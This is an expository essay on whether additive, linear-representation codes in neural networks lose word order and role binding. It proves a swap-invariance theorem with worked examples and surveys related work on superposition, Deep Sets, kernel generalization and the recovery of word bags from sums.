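# What the permutation-invariance argument against additive feature codes establishes

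## Feature sums and the question of who did what to whom

A neural network computes with lists of numbers. Each layer turns the previous layer's list into a new one, and in a language model the last list gives a prediction of the next word or piece of a word. The numbers at one layer are the activations of its neurons. The activations of a layer with d neurons form a vector of d numbers, which is also a point in d-dimensional space. In a large language model, d runs into the thousands. People can't tell what such a vector means by reading its numbers, so interpretability researchers try to find out what the vectors encode and how the network uses them.

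Much of this research relies on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which an activation vector is a sum of simpler vectors that each have a meaning. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the sum as

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

or x = Σ aᵢvᵢ for short. Here x is the activation vector. Each vᵢ is a feature vector, a direction in activation space that stands for one property or concept, and the number aᵢ gives the strength of that feature in the present input. Most of the aᵢ are zero at any one time, since a given piece of text touches on few of the things a model can represent. The hypothesis has other forms, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the name as covering a whole family, but the sum is the form that matters for word order. An additive code, more generally, is any representation that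 adds up vectors, with or without weights, one for each active feature or for each part of the thing represented.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as any function that assigns a number to a text, such as whether the text is a question or whether it is about dogs. The definition does not refer to a network. A network satisfies the hypothesis for a given set of features if each feature has one fixed vector and the network's activations on any text equal the sum of those vectors, each weighted by its feature's value for that text.

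People take the hypothesis seriously because methods built on it work. In word embeddings, which represent single words as vectors, king minus queen is close to man minus woman. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, can detect a text's sentiment by taking a weighted sum. Sparse autoencoders rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, and people can name what many of the dictionary's entries represent. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which researchers strengthened a component for the Golden Gate Bridge and the language model kept bringing up the bridge.

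### Reading a feature back out of a sum

A sum is useful to a network only if later layers can recover its parts. In a toy example from McCoy and colleagues, the vector for *dogs* is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for *jump* is [0.6, 1.8]. The vector for the sentence "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5].

We can test for *dogs* by taking the inner product of the sentence vector with the *dogs* vector, which means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results. This gives 4.75. Dividing by the *dogs* vector's inner product with itself, 4.09, gives about 1.16. The right answer is 1, because *dogs* is present once. The extra 0.16 comes from *jump*, whose vector points slightly in the direction of *dogs*, an effect Garg and colleagues call interference. There would be no interference if the feature vectors were exactly perpendicular, and there is little if they are nearly perpendicular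 and few are active at once. Wattenberg and Viégas mean this when they write that the inner product of x with vᵢ approximately returns aᵢ.

A different set of weights does better. Multiplying the first entry of the sentence vector by 1.8 and the second by −0.6, adding the products, and dividing by 3.78 gives exactly 1 for "dogs jump" and exactly 0 for *jump* alone. So the best direction for detecting a feature need not be the direction that represents it, a distinction Garg and colleagues insist on. The detecting direction has to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' vectors, but those vectors may form angles well under 90 degrees with one another.

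A readout is any function that later layers or a researcher's probe apply to a representation. It is linear if it only takes weighted sums, as both calculations above do. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum and then applies a nonlinear function, so linear readouts are a reasonable first model of what the network can extract with little computation.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. The usual answer is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features interfere with each other, but only a little, because most of them are off most of the time. Garg and colleagues worked out how far this can go when there are m features and at most k are active at once. For a fixed error tolerance, on the order of k² log m neurons are enough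 for linear readouts to recover every feature. They also proved that this can't be improved much, since linear readouts need at least on the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k) neurons. With nonlinear decoding, about k log(m/k) neurons are enough. In each case m appears only inside a logarithm, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

These results concern how many features fit and how well a readout can recover them, not what information the features omit. Even a perfect readout returns only the list of strengths a₁, …, aₘ, and under the hypothesis the activations depend on the text only through that list. Two texts with the same list therefore have the same vector, and no readout, linear or not, can distinguish them.

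### Two sentences with the same words

The sentences "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", a pair that McCoy and colleagues use, contain the same three words but describe different events. A sentence's fillers are the things it mentions (*cats*, *chase*, *dogs*), and its roles are the parts those things play (subject, verb, object). The two sentences have the same fillers and the same roles, and differ by a role swap, in which *cats* and *dogs* trade places. Binding means representing which filler goes with which role, and cognitive scientists have long called the question of how a brain or a network does this the binding problem. The term also covers the related task of representing which features belong to the same object.

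If the features are words, *dogs* can keep the vector [2.0, −0.3], and *cats* and *chase* can have the made-up vectors [1.5, 0.4] and [−0.5, 1.2]. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" then both sum to [3.0, 1.3], because addition gives the same total in any order. The vector represents a bag, an unordered collection that shows which items are present and how often, but not how they were arranged. Weighting the words doesn't distinguish the two sentences if the weights express only how clearly each concept is present, which is the meaning McCoy and colleagues suggest for them.

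The toy example fits three word vectors into two dimensions, but the two sums would still be equal if the vectors were perpendicular in a thousand dimensions. Interference makes it harder to tell which features are present, and a network can reduce it by adding neurons. Adding neurons would not make the sums differ, because the code adds the same word vectors in both cases.

The simplest way to get one vector for a whole sentence is to add or average the vectors of its words. This is a form of pooling, which means combining several vectors into one. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also pool. They keep a separate vector, called a token vector, for each position in the text, and their attention layers update each one with a weighted sum of information from other positions. By the end of a sentence, a single token vector can carry much of what came before. For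 this reason, Zhang and McCoy (2026) analyse the vector at the closing full stop in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. The objection about word order mainly concerns a single vector. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that in a transformer some relations may show up only in two token vectors taken together.

### Where the objection comes from

The example that later authors treat as the original uses pictures. It appears in Rosenblatt's *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), a book on perceptrons, which are early neural networks made of simple threshold units. Rosenblatt signed the preface in March 1961, and later authors often give that year as the date. He describes a perceptron with an artificial retina, a layer of association units wired to it, and four response units. The first two response units learn to tell a triangle from a square, wherever the figure falls on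 the retina. The other two learn to tell whether a figure is in the top or bottom half of the field, whatever its shape. The test then presents two figures at once, either a triangle above a square or a square above a triangle.

Both scenes contain both shapes and fill both positions. Rosenblatt worried that the machine might name the shape of one figure and the position of the other. For a simpler case with two response units, the book notes that an ordinary feed-forward perceptron, shown two trained stimuli together, might equally well produce any of the four possible combinations of responses. Rosenblatt proposed adding feedback from the response units to the association units. If "triangle" wins in the first pair, the feedback favours the association units that helped to signal a triangle at the top during training, and these tip the second pair toward "top". The machine should then describe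 one figure correctly and ignore the other. Rosenblatt predicted this from a qualitative analysis, and the book gives no results for the experiment. He called the larger problem of how a system decides which parts of a scene belong together as one figure "one of the most severe challenges to all theories of brain mechanisms".

The version now in circulation is closer to the one in a review by von der Malsburg (1995), in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*. Here the whole perceptual system consists of four neurons, for triangle, square, upper field and lower field. An output neuron has the job of reporting a square in the upper field, and does it by checking that the "square" and "upper" cells are both active. Show it a triangle above a square, and all four cells are active and the output neuron fires, wrongly. People make mistakes of this type too, von der Malsburg adds,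 when they get too little time to look. The review's name for the trouble is the superposition catastrophe: the features of several objects fuse into one indistinct whole. (The word has a different job here from the one it has in "more features than dimensions". Four neurons for four features are enough for the catastrophe.)

In von der Malsburg's retelling, there is nothing behind the four cells, so the arrangement is lost once they are all on. In Rosenblatt's machine, the four units are outputs, and the association units behind them still respond differently to the two scenes. They must, because the predicted answers are "triangle, top" or "square, bottom" for one scene and "square, top" or "triangle, bottom" for the other, and feedback could not steer toward the right pairing if the association units had already lost it. Rosenblatt's original example therefore shows that a set of separate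 shape and position outputs can fail to express the pairing even though the network still distinguishes the two scenes.

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, credit Rosenblatt with first pointing out a simple form of the problem. They give the example of a network with separate features for colour and shape, in which a red apple with a green pear produces the same activity as a green apple with a red pear. Wattenberg and Viégas apply the point to feature vectors. The sum of the vectors for a duck and a capybara can describe a picture that contains both animals, but the sum is the same whether the duck sits on the capybara or the capybara on the duck. They regard the sum as a good way to represent a set, and they trace the worry about representing anything more structured to Rosenblatt and to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 critique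 of neural networks.

The two papers from August 2026 challenge the linear representation hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues say that it has supported important progress, but that it seems to miss the differences between 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, between "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P", and, in an example from Lewis Carroll, between breathing when one sleeps and sleeping when one breathes. Zhang and McCoy point out that if the representation of the list 2, 1, 7 is the sum of a vector for 2, a vector for 1 and a vector for 7, then 2, 7, 1 has the same representation. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and encode it in a single vector, to reproduce such lists in the same or reverse order. The networks did so without error. A network cannot reverse a list whose order it has lost, so the vector must have contained more than the digits, and the fault must lie with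 the description that left the order out.

It is less clear what should replace that description, because the proposed repairs are also sums. To represent an ordered pair (x, y), Wattenberg and Viégas consider Ax + By, where A and B are two different matrices. McCoy and colleagues multiply each filler's vector by a vector for its role and add up the products. Under Garg and colleagues' definition, "*cats* is the subject" counts as a feature just as "the text is about cats" does, so even a plain list of features could distinguish the two sentences if it included such features. In all of these codes, the order in which the terms are added makes no difference. Does the objection apply to every code that is a sum, or only to some?

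## The argument as a theorem and the premises it uses

The objection applies to some sums and not to others, and a little algebra is enough to separate them. Every code in question has the form

x = g(f₁, r₁) + g(f₂, r₂) + … + g(fₙ, rₙ)

or x = Σ g(f, r) for short, where g(f, r) is the vector that the code adds when filler f has role r. For "cats chase dogs" the terms are g(cats, subject), g(chase, verb) and g(dogs, object). In a plain sum of word vectors, g(f, r) is the same for every role. In the code that Wattenberg and Viégas consider for ordered pairs, g(x, first) = Ax and g(y, second) = By.

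This form allows g to be any function from filler–role pairs to vectors, but requires each term to depend only on its own filler and role, not on the rest of the sentence.

### When a role swap leaves the sum unchanged

Assume for now that any filler can take any role. The following three statements are then equivalent:

1. x stays the same under every role swap.
2. g(a, r) + g(b, s) = g(b, r) + g(a, s) for all fillers a and b and all roles r and s.
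3. There are functions u and v such that g(f, r) = u(f) + v(r) for every filler and every role.

The proof starts with a sentence in which a has role r and b has role s. Swapping their roles replaces g(a, r) + g(b, s) with g(b, r) + g(a, s) and leaves the other terms unchanged. The total therefore stays the same exactly when these two sums are equal, so statements 1 and 2 are equivalent. If statement 3 holds, both sides of the equation in statement 2 equal u(a) + u(b) + v(r) + v(s), so statement 2 holds.

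To get from statement 2 to statement 3, pick any filler b₀ and any role s₀ as reference points. Putting them into statement 2 in place of b and s, and rearranging, gives

g(a, r) = g(a, s₀) + [g(b₀, r) − g(b₀, s₀)].

The first term on the right depends only on the filler, so we can call it u(a), and the bracket depends only on the role, so we can call it v(r). This completes the proof.

Adding up the terms of such a code gives x = Σ u(f) + Σ v(r). The first sum depends only on the bag of fillers, and the second depends only on the roles. Two sentences with the same bag and the same roles therefore always get the same vector, whichever filler has which role.

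The vector g(a, r) + g(b, s) − g(b, r) − g(a, s) is the amount by which a swap changes x. When it is not zero, g has a filler–role interaction, a part that cannot be written as a filler term plus a role term. So the objection holds exactly when the sum has no filler–role interaction.

Mathematicians already knew a version of this theorem for single numbers, from the problem of assigning workers to jobs. Each worker–job pair has a cost, and the task is to give each worker a different job at the lowest total cost. Ćustić and Klinz (2014) explain in *The constant objective value property for combinatorial optimization problems* that all assignments have the same total cost exactly when each pair's cost is a number for the worker plus a number for the job. They trace the result to earlier work by Berenguer on the travelling salesman problem, and they extend it to assignments with more than two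 indices by an exchange argument much like the one above. The theorem for vectors follows from treating the fillers as workers, the roles as jobs and the values of g in one dimension as costs, then applying the result to each dimension separately.

Ćustić and Klinz also found a family of more tightly constrained problems in which all the totals can be equal even though the costs do not split up in this way. Similarly, if verbs never trade places with nouns, no swap constrains the vector g(chase, verb), so it can be anything. The theorem then covers only nouns and the roles they can fill.

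### A worked example in three dimensions

Let *cats* have the vector (2, 0, 1) and *dogs* the vector (0, 1, 3). Let the subject role have the vector (1, 1, 0) and the object role the vector (0, 2, 1). The verb has the same role in both sentences and adds the same vector to each, so we can leave it out. The table gives x for five choices of g.

| Code | Cats as subject, dogs as object | Dogs as subject, cats as object |
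|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | (2, 1, 4) | (2, 1, 4) |
| Word vector plus role vector | (3, 4, 5) | (3, 4, 5) |
| Word vectors, with the subject's doubled | (4, 1, 5) | (2, 2, 7) |
| Word vector times role vector, entry by entry | (2, 2, 3) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Word vector plus role vector, then each entry squared before summing | (9, 10, 17) | (5, 8, 13) |

With role vectors added, "cats as subject" is (3, 1, 1) and "dogs as object" is (0, 3, 4). After the swap, "dogs as subject" is (1, 2, 3) and "cats as object" is (2, 2, 2). All four vectors are different, but each pair adds up to (3, 4, 5). Doubling the subject's vector is cruder, but it makes the two sentences' sums differ by (2, −1, −2), which is the *cats* vector minus the *dogs* vector.

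Even with an interaction, x can lose part of the arrangement. Suppose a code multiplies each digit in a list by its position and adds the results. Swapping digit a at position r with digit b at position s changes the total by (s − r)(a − b), so any single swap of two different digits changes the total. But the lists 1, 3, 2 and 2, 1, 3 both give 13 (1 + 6 + 6 and 2 + 2 + 9), because it takes two swaps to get from one to the other and their effects cancel. A code needs an interaction to represent order at all, but to distinguish every order it also needs enough dimensions or well-chosen numbers.

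### The interaction as a separate part of the code

The functions u and v are not unique, since we can add a fixed vector to every u(f) and subtract it from every v(r) without changing g. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, remove the ambiguity by splitting off the overall mean and requiring the filler terms to sum to zero, and the role terms likewise. Their paper is about phrases such as "a blue bike", where the factors are colour and object, but the algebra is the same. They call a set of vectors decomposable if it splits up in this way, and show that it does so exactly when the difference between two of its vectors does not depend on what the two have in common. Here this means that replacing *dogs* with *cats* must move the vector by the same amount whether the word is a subject or an object.

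The king and queen analogy in word embeddings has the same form, with gender and royalty as the factors. Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, note that the analogy is exact if and only if the interaction between gender and royalty is zero. People count this regularity as a success in the analogy, but when the factors are filler and role, it makes a sum lose the information about which filler has which role.

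Most functions g don't meet the theorem's condition of no interaction. With 100 nouns and two roles, there are 200 vectors g(f, r). The 2023 paper's bound implies that they span at most 101 dimensions if there is no interaction, whereas unrestricted vectors could span 200. A network will therefore not meet the condition exactly by accident, but it can meet it by design, as when someone averages fixed word vectors, or come close through training.

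Codes that come close are more awkward for the argument, because the theorem is about exact equality. The 2024 paper supplies a way to treat them, which is to write any g as a sum of four parts:

g(f, r) = mean + filler part + role part + h(f, r)

Simple averages give the first three parts. The filler part for *cats*, for example, is the average of g(cats, r) over all roles, minus the overall mean. The remainder h is the interaction. The sum of the first three parts over a sentence depends only on the bag and on which roles are present. Any other information in x about who did what to whom must come from Σ h(f, r).

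This sum can be small and still be readable. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) studied two-object scenes in CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors. A sum of separate vectors for the colours, shapes and other properties accounted for up to 84% of the variance in the caption vectors and 71% in the image vectors. When they subtracted this additive part, linear probes could hardly identify the individual properties, but could still identify the objects, meaning which properties went together, with 99% accuracy for captions and 85% for images. So a good additive fit does not show that a vector is a bag. Whether a readout can use the remainder depends on how large it is compared with noise and with everything else in the vector.

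### Reordering terms and adding position vectors

In every code of this form, g(cats, subject) + g(dogs, object) equals g(dogs, object) + g(cats, subject). This holds in every row of the table, and reordering the terms loses no information because the same two terms are present either way. A role swap is a different operation, which replaces those terms with g(dogs, subject) and g(cats, object).

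The commutativity of addition therefore doesn't prove by itself that the sum loses the order of the sentence. The new terms must also add up to the same vector as the old ones, which is the no-interaction condition. This condition is easy to miss with plain word vectors because it obviously holds, since the new terms are the same vectors as the old ones.

A repair for the problem can therefore itself be a sum. For the code Ax + By, the interaction is (A − B)(x − y), which is zero only if A and B have the same effect on x − y. McCoy and colleagues add up products of filler and role vectors, and these products have an interaction for much the same reason as the entry-by-entry products in the table.

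Adding a position vector to each word looks like an obvious remedy, but if the sum follows directly, it fails:

Σ (wᵢ + pᵢ) = Σ wᵢ + Σ pᵢ

Here wᵢ is the vector of the i-th word and pᵢ is the vector of the i-th position. The position vectors have a separate sum, which is the same for every sentence of that length. This would still be true if the position vectors were longer, random or learned.

The word "directly" matters because a nonlinear step may come between adding the position and taking the sum. In the last row of the table, the code squares each entry first. Since (w + p)² = w² + 2wp + p², the middle term depends on the word and the position jointly, and the two sentences get different totals. Squaring *after* the sum would give (9, 16, 25) for both. Not every nonlinear step makes the totals differ. ReLU, a function many networks use, replaces negative numbers with zero. It would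 leave the vectors in this example unchanged, because none of them has a negative entry, and the two totals would still be equal. The function has to be nonlinear over the range of values that the code actually uses.

### Which premises the argument needs

A reader of the informal argument might blame the code's failure on the single vector, the way the code represents each word, the weights or the linear probe. The theorem lets us check whether each of these is responsible.

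The argument needs a single pooled vector. Suppose a network adds role vectors to word vectors but keeps the resulting vectors separate. It then has (3, 1, 1) and (0, 3, 4) for one sentence, and (1, 2, 3) and (2, 2, 2) for the other. These collections differ whatever the order of the vectors within each. The network loses the role information only when it adds the vectors together, so the objection does not automatically carry over to a transformer with one vector per token, where reordering the inputs raises separate questions.

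The argument also requires the pooling to be a sum or an average. If the network instead kept the larger of the two values in each dimension, it would get (3, 3, 4) for one sentence and (2, 2, 3) for the other, so the result would depend on the roles even though the role vectors were only added.

But a single vector is not enough to cause the problem. We could put the two word vectors end to end, subject first, and get (2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 3) for one sentence and (0, 1, 3, 2, 0, 1) for the other. Each is a single vector, and the first is the sum of (2, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 3). The roles are kept because g puts the same word in different dimensions depending on its role, which is an interaction.

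So the argument depends most on the premise that there is no interaction, which is also the premise people are most likely to assume without noticing. They assume it when they speak of "the vector for *cats*", because a single vector that is added whenever cats are present cannot depend on what the cats are doing.

What about the weights? It may seem that the argument needs a separate premise to keep the features' coefficients fixed. It doesn't, because this is a special case of having no interaction. If the code multiplies the vector w(f) by a number c(r) that depends on the role, the interaction is

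(c(r) − c(s)) · (w(a) − w(b)).

For two words with different vectors, this is zero only if the two roles have the same coefficient. Coefficients that depend only on the word, as when a code gives less weight to very common words, don't affect the argument, since c(f)w(f) is just another function of the filler. If subjects get a coefficient of 2 and objects get 1, the feature strengths depend on the roles, so a plain list of those strengths distinguishes "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats".

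Using coefficients in this way can make them ambiguous. A coefficient of 2 on *cats* could mean that cats are the subject, or that the text is very clearly about cats. A readout that receives only the product c·w can't always distinguish the two meanings, so this type of code works best when the coefficients have no other use.

The argument does not assume a linear readout, because no function, linear or not, can tell two equal vectors apart. Garg and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into the claim that a network *represents* features linearly and the claim that later layers can *access* them linearly. The argument concerns only the first claim.

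### What a linear readout cannot compute

Linear access has a cost of its own, and it is easy to confuse it with the loss of roles because the algebra is nearly the same. Take an activation vector x = Σ aᵢvᵢ and a readout that computes a weighted sum of its entries, with weights c. The output is

c·x = Σ aᵢ (c·vᵢ).

Each c·vᵢ is a fixed number, so the output is a sum with one term per feature. A feature's contribution cannot depend on which other features are present.

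Now ask whether a text mentions exactly one of cats and dogs, a function known as exclusive-or. Let s be the readout's output in each of the four cases. Since every feature adds a fixed amount,

s(neither) + s(both) = s(cats only) + s(dogs only).

The correct answers are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and 0 + 0 is not 1 + 1. A threshold that turns the output into a yes or a no would not help, because the two outputs on the right would have to lie above it and the two on the left below it, so the sums could not be equal.

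"And" is easier, because a linear readout followed by a threshold can compute it. The readout counts the animals, which gives 2 when both are present and at most 1 otherwise, and a threshold at 1.5 separates these cases. Without the threshold, a linear readout cannot output exactly 1 when both animals are present and 0 otherwise, because the same equation would require 0 + 1 = 0 + 0.

In both examples the vector contains all the information the readout needs. If a and b are 1 or 0 depending on whether cats and dogs are present, exclusive-or is a + b − 2ab, which a network can compute with one more nonlinear layer. But if swapping the roles leaves x unchanged, no additional layer can distinguish the two role assignments.

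A linear probe's failure to recover which features belong together is weak evidence that a vector is a bag, because the vector may hold that information in a form the probe can't read. Suppose a vector has two entries, m and n, each equal to 1 or −1. They have the same sign when cats chase dogs and opposite signs when dogs chase cats, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither entry alone helps to tell who chases whom, and no weighted sum of them with a threshold gets all four cases right, but their product does. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, found something similar in the summary vector of one image model. Linear probes recovered 0.8% of the information about which features belonged together, beyond the features themselves, while probes that could also multiply entries recovered 37.9%.

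### What a trained readout does with new combinations

A readout that could in principle compute the right answer must still learn it from examples, and it will be given combinations that those examples did not include. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) worked out how kernel models respond to such combinations. A kernel model applies a fixed transformation, which may be highly nonlinear, to its input and trains only a linear readout of the result. Its output for a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training examples.

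Each input in their theory has several components, such as the subject and object of a sentence. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components match, and show in an appendix that the main result still holds if similarity also depends on which components match. The simplest such input is a list of ones and zeros with an entry for each possible value of each component. A linear readout of this list adds up one number per component, and on some tasks it cannot fit its training data. A very wide neural network with random weights also preserves the required pattern of similarities, but a linear readout of it can fit any training data.

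New combinations are another matter. Suppose that the training data include sentences with *cats* as the subject and sentences with *dogs* as the object, but never the two together. A training sentence can then match the new sentence in its subject, in its object or in neither. Let k be the similarity of two sentences with nothing in common, k + δ₁ the similarity of two with the same subject, and k + δ₂ the similarity of two with the same object. If training gives each example t a weight aₜ, the model's answer is

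k · (sum of all aₜ) + δ₁ · (sum of aₜ over examples with *cats* as subject) + δ₂ · (sum of aₜ over examples with *dogs* as object).

The first part is a constant, the second depends only on the subject and the third only on the object. A pair that occurred in training also has a term for the pair as a whole, which allows the model to fit any training data. A new pair has no such term, so the model can only add up what it has learned about the two words separately. With more components, the model adds up a value for each component and for each combination of components that occurred together in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity.

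The model can still distinguish subjects from objects under this result. The value for *cats* as subject can differ from its value as object, so the model can answer differently after a swap, but only because the input already had separate entries for the two roles. The kernel theory concerns what a readout can learn from a code that has kept the roles, and does not help when the code has lost them.

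The model still cannot solve some tasks. Let A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and let the task be to decide whether two items belong together. People who learn that A goes with B and B with C can infer that A goes with C. If the pairs (A, C), (D, F), (A, F) and (D, C) are all new, the model's answers to the first two must have the same total as its answers to the last two, because the same four values go into both. The right answers are yes, yes, no and no, which is the exclusive-or pattern again. The model can solve a similar-looking task, inferring A > C from A > B and B > C, because a sum can express it. The model can learn a rank for each item and subtract one rank from the other.

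Models can still fail on the tasks that are within reach. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained models to add two hidden numbers, using only pairs in which at least one number was zero. During training, the model fits part of each answer with a term specific to that pair. That term is missing for new pairs, so the model's answers are too small, an effect they call a memorization leak. In one of their examples, where the representation puts 40% of its emphasis on each component and 20% on the pair, their formula gives two-thirds of the correct answer.

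In another task, a context signal indicates which of two features determines the answer. The model can solve it if it has seen each context with each feature. But in the hardest version, the context alone predicts two-thirds of the training answers. Some models relied on that shortcut and got every new combination wrong, while others got every one right.

Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers on image versions of the addition and context tasks. A conjunction-wise additive formula predicted the networks' answers well, although the networks could in principle have learned something quite different. But both tasks have conjunction-wise additive solutions, so the experiments don't show that ordinary networks are limited to such formulas when a task requires more. They did not test large language models, and they note that networks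 that change their internal representations during training may escape the limits of the kernel theory.

### What the vector adds once the bag is known

The theorem concerns whether two vectors are equal. To measure what a vector contains, researchers often use mutual information instead, which is the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write A for the arrangement, that is, which filler has which role, and B for the bag. If g has no interaction and the set of roles is fixed, x is a function of B, and so

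I(A; x | B) = 0.

Anyone who already knows the bag learns nothing more about the roles from x, whatever the readout or the probability distribution over sentences.

Huang and colleagues use a quantity of this type to measure binding in images. They write O for the list of objects in a scene, such as "red square" and "blue circle", F for the list of features that occur in it, and Z for the network's representation. Their measure is I(O; Z | F), the information Z gives about the objects once the features are known, and they prove that it equals I(O; Z) − I(F; Z). This holds because the objects determine the features, so the information Z gives about the objects is the information it gives about the features plus I(O; Z | F).

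Their F is not quite a bag, however, because it records whether a feature is present but not how often. A scene with a red square and a blue circle has the same F as one that also has a red circle, since red, blue, square and circle are present in both. A plain sum of feature vectors would still distinguish the scenes, because the second sum includes *red* and *circle* twice. So a code without any interaction can score above zero on this measure just because it reflects the counts. Testing the theorem's condition requires holding the counts fixed as well.

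A readout of a bag can sometimes guess the roles better than chance, because the words themselves can make one arrangement more likely. Suppose that in some collection of texts, when *cats*, *chase* and *mice* occur together in a sentence, the cats are the subject 95% of the time. A readout that recognises these three words and always answers "cats" will be right 95% of the time, without any information about word order. About 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the subject remain, and x cannot reduce them. If *cats* and *dogs* are equally likely to be the subject, the same kind of readout is right 50% of the time and a full bit remains. High accuracy at naming subjects is therefore compatible with a pure bag, unless the test contains each set of words in both arrangements equally often.

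## Averaged word vectors, where every premise holds

The average of a sentence's word vectors meets every condition of the theorem. A program such as word2vec learns one fixed vector for each word, so *cats* has the same vector in every role and there is no filler–role interaction. Dividing by the number of words doesn't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", because both have three words.

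This was once the usual method. Mitchell and Lapata (2008), in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, called averaging the commonest way to combine word vectors, and they placed the plain sum in a larger family of models for combining two words u and v:

p = Au + Bv

Here A and B are matrices. Mitchell and Lapata call the whole family additive, which is a little confusing because only some of its members keep word order. The family includes the code for ordered pairs that Wattenberg and Viégas consider, as well as the plain sum u + v, which Mitchell and Lapata class as a "bag of words" model.

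In their toy example, *horse* has the vector (0, 6, 2, 10, 4) and *run* has (1, 8, 4, 4, 0). The plain sum is (1, 14, 6, 14, 4) whichever word comes first. If the first word is weighted by 0.4 and the second by 0.6, "horse run" becomes (0.6, 7.2, 3.2, 6.4, 1.6) and "run horse" becomes (0.4, 6.8, 2.8, 7.6, 2.4).

Mitchell and Lapata also tried multiplying the two word vectors entry by entry, which gives (0, 48, 8, 40, 0) in either order. In the earlier worked example, entry-by-entry products kept the roles because each word's vector was multiplied by a vector for its role. Multiplying the word vectors by each other doesn't keep the roles. The product matched people's ratings of sentence similarity better than the sum did, but each test sentence had one noun and an intransitive verb, as in "the fire glowed", so there were no two nouns to swap.

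To show what averaging misses, Mitchell and Lapata borrowed two sentences from a 1997 paper by Landauer and colleagues, *How Well Can Passage Meaning be Derived without Using Word Order?* They present the two as having exactly the same words. In the first, the one who hits the bottle is "the office worker with the serious drinking problem", not the sales manager. In the second, the office manager has been drinking and hits "the problem sales worker with a bottle".

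The two sentences contain almost the same words. The first has *the* four times and *was* once, while the second has *the* twice, *was* twice and an *a*. Mitchell and Lapata (2010), in *Composition in Distributional Models of Semantics*, changed "a bottle" to "the bottle", which leaves one surplus *the* in the first sentence and one surplus *was* in the second. Both sentences are 21 words long, so their averages differ by the vector for *the* minus the vector for *was*, divided by 21. A readout could use this difference to tell the sentences apart, but it has nothing to do with who hit whom. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" are a cleaner test because they contain exactly the same words.

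### What a sum can keep

A sum loses the arrangement, but does it have to lose anything else? Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved that it doesn't, if we can choose the vectors. Take any function f of a set X whose possible items are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Then f ignores the order of the items if and only if it has the form

f(X) = ρ( Σ φ(x) )

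where the sum runs over the items x in X, φ turns each item into a number or vector, and ρ is some function of the total.

One direction is immediate, since reordering the items doesn't change the sum. For the other, the proof gives item number c the value φ = 4⁻ᶜ. If *cats*, *chase* and *dogs* are items 1, 2 and 3, their sum is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 = 21/64, and no other set of items has that sum. Because each sum identifies one set, ρ can map it to the right answer for that set.

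Unlike a set, a sentence can contain repeats. Four copies of item 2 add up to 1/4, the same as one copy of item 1, so this choice of φ fails for bags in which a word can occur four times. Giving each word the logarithm of a different prime number avoids the problem, because the sum is then the logarithm of the product of those primes, and a whole number has only one factorisation into primes.

Words are countable, so the theorem covers them. Zaheer and colleagues proved less for items that vary continuously. If the set always has M numbers between 0 and 1, every continuous function that ignores their order has the same form, with φ(x) = (1, x, x², …, xᴹ). For fixed-size sets of vectors, they showed that functions of this form can approximate any continuous function that ignores order as closely as we like. They conjectured that the exact form also holds for sets of varying size.

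The readout ρ can be nonlinear, so it can compute things that depend on several items at once. For example, it can compute the product of two numbers as half the difference between the square of their sum and the sum of their squares. For 2 and 5, this is (49 − 29)/2 = 10. Ignoring order can also help when the task doesn't depend on it. Zaheer and colleagues trained networks to add up at most ten digits and tested them on up to a hundred. The network built around a sum did much better on the long lists than recurrent networks that read the digits in sequence.

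The items can be bare words or filler–role pairs such as (cats, subject). With pairs, φ corresponds to g in the theorem about role swaps.

The theorem also assumes unrealistic numerical precision. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the last word would add 4 to the power of −50,000, which no real network could detect. Word2vec also doesn't choose its vectors to make sums easy to decode, so the theorem doesn't show whether a sum of ordinary word vectors preserves the bag.

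### Getting the words back

Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018), in *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*, start by writing the bag as a list b with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, giving the number of times it occurs. If A is the matrix whose columns are the word vectors, the sum is

z = Ab.

There are far more words than dimensions, so many different lists give the same z. But a real document uses only a small part of the vocabulary, so almost all the entries of b are zero. A simple method from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering such lists from a few weighted sums, is to choose the list with the smallest total among those that give z and have no negative entries.

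This works if there is a vector c whose inner product is 1 with every word vector in the document and less than 1 with every other word vector. Geometrically, a flat surface passes through the document's word vectors and leaves the rest of the vocabulary on the same side as the origin. The inner product of c with z equals the number of words in the document, because each word contributes 1. Any other list that gives the same z must give the same inner product. A word from outside the document contributes less than 1 per copy, so a list that includes one must have a larger total. The smallest total therefore belongs to a list that uses only the document's words, and there is just one such list if their vectors are linearly independent.

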